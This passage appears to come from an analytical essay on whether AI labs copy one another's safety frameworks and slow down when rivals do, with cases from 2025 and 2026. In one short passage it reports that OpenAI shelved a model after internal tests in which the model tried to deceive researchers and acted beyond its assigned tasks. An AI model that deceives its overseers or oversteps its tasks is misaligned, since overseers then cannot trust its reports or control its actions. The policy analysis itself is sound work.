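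Other similarities come from the law. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem elsewhere. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons unconvincing. A year later "harmful manipulation" appeared in OpenAI's legal document, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control, the other three dangers that the EU code singles out. Google signed the code and also covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and its framework covers the other three dangers but not manipulation. This comparison includes only three companies, but it suggests that OpenAI brought manipulation back because of the code rather than a rival's example.

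The code could also make labs' safety policies strategic complements by law. Its signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If one lab finds a better way to test for a danger, the code could then require the other signatories to improve their tests too, much as negligence law can.

### Similar documents, different demands

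The frameworks are more alike in structure than in what they require. Early versions of Anthropic's framework required the company to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development at its highest danger level, Critical, until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment and raises concerns about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially for hacking.

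xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company finished the final version in August 2025, three months later than it had promised. The Future of Life Institute still gave xAI a failing grade in 2026, so publishing a framework evidently doesn't make a lab careful in the eyes of outside reviewers.

Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "commercially practicable", which lets the company decide how much protection it can afford.

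Google's framework has become stricter in some respects. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April 2026 version for starting to manage some risks before they become severe and for raising the security standard. The new standard includes background checks, a dedicated team to watch for insider threats, and round-the-clock response to attacks, all of which cost money. But the review calls the governance section thin. For example, Google doesn't say who can block a release, and it will involve outside experts only "as needed".

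Google's change does not look like a response to Anthropic, which was moving in the opposite direction on two related points. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its main security standard protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it turned its most demanding planned security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

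### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

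Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards of strength 80 on some scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 50. OpenAI may then lower its requirement to anything above 50. If the rival had chosen 30, OpenAI could go almost as low as 30. Over this range the slope can be anything from zero, if OpenAI never uses the clause, to nearly 1. If the rival instead raises its safeguards from 80 to 90, the clause doesn't apply and the slope is zero. Under this clause, safety is therefore a strategic complement only when rivals lower their safeguards.

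The requirement to stay above the rival limits the damage. If two labs both had this clause and both started at 80, neither could begin a race to the bottom, because each could loosen its safeguards only after the other had. But a third lab without such a policy could still lead both to loosen theirs.

OpenAI may have taken this idea from Anthropic too. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if any developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's clause appeared six months later, in the same document that credits Anthropic's updated policy for the two reports. Labs could evidently copy escape clauses as easily as safeguards, though OpenAI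 doesn't say where its clause came from.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company take rivals into account without a special procedure. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers the safeguards on other companies' public models, among other factors. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what others apply to similar models.

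The argument about marginal risk is sound if the rival has almost no safeguards, but not if the rival's are just somewhat weaker. Suppose Google's safeguards fail against 1% of attackers and a rival's fail against 95%. An attacker who can try both models succeeds about 95% of the time, and would succeed 96% of the time if Google let its own failure rate rise to 20%. Now suppose the rival's safeguards fail against only 30%. The same loosening by Google would raise the attacker's chance from 31% to 44%. (Both calculations assume that the two models' safeguards fail independently.)

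Google applies this reasoning to releases that people could misuse, but it doesn't list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. This distinction makes sense because a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, whereas one company's loss of control over its AI doesn't make another company's AI any safer.

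Meta has no equally explicit rule in the relevant parts of its framework, but rivals could affect one of its thresholds. A model can count as critical if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce that risk. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it. The effect is limited because a model that would substantially contribute to such an attack still needs safeguards before release. For its main hacking scenarios, Meta also compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do in a world without advanced AI, so a careless rival doesn't weaken this standard.

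### When rivals are more careful

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that some of its safeguards depend on rivals being careful. It used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors have them or if it is clearly ahead. An appendix to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three such cases.

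| What Anthropic has strong or clear evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
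| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To show that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying if necessary for as long as its lead lasts |

In the first two cases, safety efforts are complements, and this time Anthropic raises its effort when its rivals raise theirs. The third case concerns rivals' progress more than their safeguards, but it also implies complementarity if rivals slow down so much that Anthropic gains a clear lead, because Anthropic would then have to become more careful.

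The first promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence of good safeguards at every competitor close to building such a model. Suppose there are five such competitors, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining that evidence for each. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence for all five only about a third of the time. One secretive lab is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, even if that lab is careful.

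The first and third promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or dramatically speed up a top research team in a sensitive field. Williams and Freund describe this as a very high bar.

None of these clauses describes a lab doing less because its rivals do more. This is weak evidence against free-riding, since a lab that planned to free-ride would be unlikely to announce it. But a lab that loosens its safeguards after a rival does has a strong incentive to say publicly that it had no choice.

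### The companies' case and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on all developers. If it paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, it says, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to its rivals' expected rather than actual behavior. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

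Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. For example, the research institute RAND considers its highest level of security against theft currently unattainable.

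Google likewise argues that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is the weakest-link case from the theory of joint safety, in which a firm gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful firm. It describes theft and misuse fairly well, but accidents less well, because a lab that keeps its own models under control removes one source of danger whatever the others do.

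Critics think these clauses give labs an excuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause a day after the company published it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, criticizes Anthropic for no longer committing to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first.

Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that the old policy already had an escape clause, that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that it is better to be honest than to leave a promise in place that one won't fulfil. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a pause.

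The change of default still matters because evidence about rivals is usually poor. If Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, where the old one kept the strong ones. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the race they are in. "It's their fault", he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, published in March 2026. He argues that the companies spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

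This is a strong reply to a company that says it would be careful if its rivals were, because a law that binds every competitor would require those rivals to be careful too. Williams and Freund argue, more mildly, that Anthropic does less to promote regulation than its own argument implies it should. The reply is weaker when the rivals are labs abroad, which a US law might not reach.

### The White House accord

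On 29 September 2026 the heads of US technology companies met President Trump and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to conduct internal audits.

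The accord is voluntary and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it risks embarrassment, not a legal penalty. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so it should change little under Gan's race model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

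Outside audits could go further than Google's promise to involve experts as needed, or Anthropic's policy, which requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances. But Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, added independent auditors with little visible effect on accidents or pollution, so much will depend on what the evaluators check. If all six companies hire evaluators in 2027, that will be little evidence of whether they copy each other, because they made the same promise on the same day.

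### Paperwork or costly effort?

The practices that demonstrably spread between labs were mostly documents and processes. Labs adopted each other's danger thresholds, reports and criteria, sometimes crediting the source. Somebody has to run the tests and write the reports, but that is a much smaller burden than delaying a model or making it hard to steal.

Filters that block help with biological weapons are the best candidate for a costly safety measure that labs copied from one another. Anthropic turned on its filters in May 2025 and says that some other companies have since built similar ones. But OpenAI had already promised in April 2025 to put strong safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If several labs' models became dangerous at about the same time, each lab could have built filters because of its own policy rather than by copying. To tell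 which happened, a researcher would need to know when each lab began work on its filters, how much it spent, and how dangerous it then thought its models were.

Anthropic's more expensive or revealing practices have spread less. Since February 2026 it has promised to publish reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions in this way, and Google's April update didn't add such reports. Meta promised regular risk assessments of internal models, but it will send summaries to the authorities, not necessarily to the public. California requires such reports, so the law explains Meta's promise at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

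Anthropic lost a major customer over a refusal that OpenAI didn't copy, at least not in full. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

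Weaker promises may spread more easily than stronger ones. In March 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Meta's 2025 framework had called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold. The version it announced on 8 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, allows development to continue if Meta judges the catastrophic risk acceptable. Six weeks is a short time to rewrite such a policy, so Meta may have planned the change long before Anthropic's rewrite.

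## Do AI labs slow down when a rival does?

Several times in 2026, an AI lab held back a model or paused training, leaving its rivals to choose between slowing down too and trying to get ahead. These decisions slowed the labs or reduced their sales, so they are better evidence of safety effort than published policies. No rival clearly delayed a model in response. The only step a rival quickly matched was a promise to let in outside evaluators, which does little to slow a lab down.

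Most of this evidence is of the grade 1 type because it concerns what labs did after a rival became more careful. But it is weak, because labs rarely publish their original schedules and the same events often affected all the labs at once.

### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with several months for earlier ones. People who knew about the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, but automated tests mainly look for dangers that someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

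If competition did shorten the tests, that is grade 4 evidence about how intense competition affects safety. It doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to shorter tests at other labs, or that it would have tested longer if Google or Anthropic had.

### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models, giving up sales to customers outside the approved group. OpenAI and Google later released models with similar hacking abilities.

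This could mean they took the customers Anthropic had turned away. But a new model takes months to build, so both companies had probably started on theirs before April and might have released them whatever Anthropic did. Showing that Anthropic's restraint made its rivals less careful would require evidence that they released their models sooner than planned, or with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's announcement also prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, so later releases depended partly on the government.

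Restricting access to a model can do some good even if rivals don't restrict theirs. If the people who maintain vulnerable software get access first, they can fix flaws before attackers have a similar model.

### A quiet August

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in in July forced the company to pause its model training. A few weeks later, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the whole frontier seemed to have paused. Siegler compared the labs to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and may not overtake.

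If several labs slowed down together that August, they had reasons besides OpenAI's pause. Siegler notes that the labs had no formal agreement, but that the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release. A lab with a finished model might have waited to see what the government would require. The break-in also gave every lab reason to worry about its own tests, and a slowdown in response to that would be grade 2 evidence. A few weeks without a major release could also be chance.

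OpenAI had paused training for a second time by late September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### A promise matched within a day

In September Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that, whatever other labs did, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Altman replied, "we will do the same" (reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 12 September 2026).

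OpenAI's response to Anthropic was the fastest and most explicit in these cases. But Altman also wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar. Outside evaluators require a lab to give up some secrecy and staff time, but they don't stop it from training its next model. Later that month, all the major US labs endorsed outside evaluators in the White House accord, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI would have done in response to Anthropic alone.

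Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worth making to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. Chemical companies were similarly motivated to protect their shared reputation after Bhopal.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also backed Amodei's call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But ten days after the essay, *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) pointed out that all these companies were still building what they said they feared. The White House science adviser had told the labs they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

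### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

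Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. Another upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks. Releasing a model that deceives its users could also have cost OpenAI sales and led to lawsuits, so the company had a reason to shelve it whatever its rivals were doing.

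Google kept releasing models, and Gray Swan's tracker lists new ones from November. But the failure of OpenAI's model on a test gave Google no obvious reason to hold back its own. Longer testing at Google would be better evidence of a response, though outsiders might not see it.

Anthropic postponed work on its next model about two months later. This could have been a late response to OpenAI's decision, but Anthropic gave a different reason.

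### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

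The six-week delay was a significant sacrifice for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead. At the rate Gan's race model assumes, it would reduce a lab's odds of beating any one rival by about a tenth.

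Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude models before AI reaches a critical level. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's recommendation. The actual delay would be even shorter, since Anthropic could continue its research with older models.

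OpenAI echoed the Anthropic CEO's call for guardrails the same day, according to the headline of Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). It is much too early to say whether any rival will delay its own training.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay. It faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Its new shareholders didn't seem to mind the delay, as the share price rose about 8% in early trading that day. But the price had fallen below the initial offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. A higher share price could encourage rivals to announce their own delays, but it is not evidence that they will.

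Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives since September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when it first called for a slowdown. A leader might gain from a rule that slows everyone, because rivals would find it harder to overtake it. This motive explains the call for a joint slowdown better than it explains a delay Anthropic imposed only on itself.

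### Holding back releases while building more

A lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

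OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson mentioned the pretraining delay, six days before Amodei's announcement.

Release dates are also a poor measure of how fast a lab is moving. A lab that doesn't release a model gives up sales, but it can use the model, and the computing power that would have served customers, to build the next one. If two labs both stopped releasing their best models, they could appear to be slowing down while developing new ones faster than before. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models and also delayed full internal use of one. Only the delay in internal use directly limits how much the model can speed up Anthropic's research.

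### What these cases can show

| Action | Cost to the lab | What rivals did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens safety tests (reported April 2025) | None; it saved time | Unknown | More efficient testing |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April 2026) | Sales to other customers | OpenAI and Google later released models with similar hacking abilities | Rivals' models were probably under way already |
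| OpenAI pauses training (July 2026) | Training time | The frontier seemed quiet for some weeks | Warning from the break-in, planned government vetting, chance |
| Anthropic promises evaluators access (September 2026) | Some secrecy and staff time | OpenAI promised the same at once | OpenAI was already discussing how to slow down |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | An October release | Google released new models by mid-November; Anthropic announced a delay two months later | Existing release plans, Anthropic's own security concerns |
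| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | At least six weeks and the work of over 100 staff | OpenAI also called for guardrails | Too soon to judge |

The last five rows, in which a lab became more careful, are enough to disprove some sweeping claims. Two labs slowed down without an agreement, so a lab can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks. Rivals also don't always follow a lab that becomes more careful, at least not quickly or visibly.

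Five cases are too few to establish the slope. If rivals responded at random, and each response was equally likely to look like matching or like taking advantage, all five would still point the same way about one time in 16. The actual responses were mixed. The cases also aren't independent, because the same two companies made all five decisions, four of them within about five months. A few weeks may also be too short to judge a rival's response, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a follower races until it has caught up and only then slows down.

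A better test would compare rivals' plans before and after a lab announces a delay. To allow this comparison, outside evaluators could record each lab's planned training and release dates every month. If Anthropic announced a delay and OpenAI then moved its own dates back, with no new rule or accident to explain the change, that would be much better evidence than anything in the table.

### Is slowing down a prisoner's dilemma?

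In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. It says that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

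In a true prisoner's dilemma, a rival's caution makes no difference to what a lab should do. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by racing, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

Now suppose that racing ahead of a careful rival is worth only 2.5, because the racing lab might cause a disaster that ruins it too. A lab would still race against a racing rival, but would slow down if it expected its rival to. The labs' public statements fit either case, since in both a lab loses by slowing down alone and gains if both labs slow down.

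If a lab would slow down once it was sure its rival had, labs mainly need a way to trust and check each other's restraint, which embedded evaluators might provide. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab would race even if it were certain its rival had slowed down, so only a penalty for racing would help.

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Anthropic took only the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment.

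### Can one lab's example change the others?

Amodei also argues that a careful lab can lead its rivals to be more careful, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

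Competition for staff could make safety a strategic complement even if customers ignored safety. But this is Amodei's own account, and a rival may be interested in a practice without spending money on it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them to fit in at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that by trying to lead on capabilities so that it can lead on safety, Anthropic encourages rivals to race on both. Amodei admits there is a tension, because he thinks being ahead gives a lab more influence but also speeds up the field. Wanting that influence gives a lab a reason not to slow down so much that it loses its lead, which may be why Amodei favours short delays over a long pause.

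### Would restraint hand the lead to others?

The main argument against slowing down alone is that a less careful lab would take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

An invented example shows when this argument holds. A careful lab has a 60% chance of building a dangerous AI first, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its rival has a 40% chance of being first, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is. The overall risk of disaster is 11%.

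- If the careful lab stops altogether, its rival will certainly be first, and the risk rises to 20%.
- If it delays a little, its chance of being first might fall to 55%. If it uses the time to halve its own risk of disaster, the overall risk falls slightly, to 10.4%.
- If its rival also uses the delay to become safer, and cuts its own risk to 15%, the overall risk falls to 8.1%.

A short delay can therefore reduce the risk even if rivals don't respond, while a complete stop could increase it. In this example, the delay reduces the risk as long as the careful lab's chance of being first stays above about 51%. The argument against restraint is weaker if the rival is just as careful, because a change of leader then does no harm.

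President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in other ways, such as by limiting exports.

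The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, replies that slowing down US labs would slow down Chinese ones too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods. If US models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Their slowdown would be involuntary, so it wouldn't show whether they respond to caution with caution.

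How much foreign labs would slow down if US labs did is an open question. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of US models. If the share is large, coordination among US labs alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much sooner. The essay presents this as speculation. It also suggests that US labs could release new abilities more slowly while continuing to advance internally. This would protect their lead but do little about the dangers of the internal models.

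Lifland and colleagues published their proposal in August 2026. It would have the US government slow all domestic labs, so that none would have to go first. They offer four options:

- **A temporary pause** on making frontier models more capable, including models that labs use only internally.
- **Limits on computing power.** For example, a lab might have to use 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5% for everything else.
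- **A limit on AI used for AI research.** Labs could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. That is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's waiting period.
- **A maximum level of risk**, judged by outside assessors, such as less than 1% existential risk a month. A lab exactly at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, so the limit would need to be much lower if the slowdown lasted for years.

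The second option would address the problem of labs that stop releasing models but keep racing internally, because it would require them to reserve most of their computing power for customers.

Domestic rules may still not slow AI development for long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. If China's government still seemed determined to race, he would have US labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.
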